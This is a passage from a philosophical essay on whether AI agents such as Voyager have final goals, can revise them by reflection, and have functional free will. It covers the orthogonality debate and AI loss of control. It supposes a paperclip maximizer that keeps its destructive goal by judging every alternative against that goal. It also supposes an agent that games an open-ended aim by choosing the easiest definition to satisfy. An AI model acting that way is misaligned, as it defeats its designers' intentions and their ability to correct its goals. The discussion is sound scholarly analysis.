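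The problem of fineness also looks different if ends can be indeterminate. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition added. But a writer may want to write a good book about her village without yet wanting either an oral history or a thriller. No experiment could then reveal which one she really wants, because she hasn't settled that. Similarly, if an agent is told to discover diverse things, there may be no fact about the agent that determines whether a second kind of flower counts.

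### Could an agent revise its final goal?

Agents such as Voyager constantly revise their tasks, but their programmers supply the broad aim. The agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study could even modify or replace a task that a user gave it, though its choices still depended on its designers' instructions. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Its critics and defenders disagree about whether a system more capable than these agents could come to reject its final goal by reasoning.

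Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals. People also have general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was worth doing and stop. They see no reason why a machine that greatly exceeded people in virtually every area of thought couldn't do the same. They conclude that people who warn of catastrophe can't assume both that a machine will have general intelligence and that it will never question a destructive goal.

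Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, accepts that such a machine could reflect on its final goal but thinks it would rarely change it. Suppose its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is its present goal, so it works out which choice would lead to more paperclips. The answer will almost always be to keep the goal it has.

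Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to make a huge number of paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximizer would then give up its original goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could change his conclusion.

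His argument is strong for a machine whose goal ranks every possible outcome, because such a goal also ranks the outcomes of changing it. The idea that a person needs some standard to begin with is close to Frankfurt's. But people usually have several ends and can judge one in light of the others, as Kate does when she compares surgery with the other things she cares about. Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals in this way, but greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily give a machine the other ends it needs to do the same.

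Häggström argues that if the paperclip machine switched to a worthier goal, its goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This is consistent, but it would treat any change of final goal as evidence of a hidden one, much as an instrumentalist can always claim that the writer had cared about the old fisherman all along. It rules out changing final goals through reflection only by redescribing the cases where this seems to happen.

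An open-ended final goal leaves more room for reasoning even if Häggström is right. A machine told to discover diverse things can't choose a definition of "diverse" just by asking which one would lead to more diverse discoveries, because each definition would count them differently. It could pick the definition that is easiest to satisfy, such as one that counts every grain of sand as a separate discovery, or look for one that fits the other things its designers asked for. It wouldn't have to abandon its goal in either case, but the two choices could lead it to act very differently.

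### Free will in Minecraft

In *Artificial intelligence and free will*, Martela (2025) argues that Voyager already has what he calls functional free will. Drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Christian List, he sets three conditions: an agent must act on goals, have genuine alternatives and control what it does. He argues that the "best (and only viable)" explanation of Voyager's behaviour is that it meets them (quoted in The Debrief, *Does ‘Minecraft’ Have Free Will?*), and he makes the same claim about an imaginary killer drone. He regards functional free will as a step towards moral responsibility, but not as enough for it.

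One objection is that an engineer can explain Voyager by describing its prompts and code without mentioning goals. Martela can answer that such an explanation is far too long to be useful, and that anyone who wants to predict what Voyager will do next should ask what it is trying to make. This works well for the stone shovel, because an observer who knows Voyager is trying to make one can predict that it will look for sticks, try again if its code fails, and stop once it has the shovel.

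It works less well for the aim of discovering diverse things. If Voyager is given the random list of tasks, it still pursues each task, chooses between ways of doing it and responds to failure, so it seems to meet Martela's conditions about as well as before. But the aim no longer affects which tasks it pursues. An agent could therefore have functional free will in how it makes a shovel without having any choice about what the shovel is for.

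In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes the ability to reset them. They distinguish higher-level goals from the lower-level goals that serve them. Voyager could set and drop lower-level goals such as making a shovel, but it couldn't replace its higher-level goal of discovery with, say, building a town, which its programmers could have done by editing a sentence.
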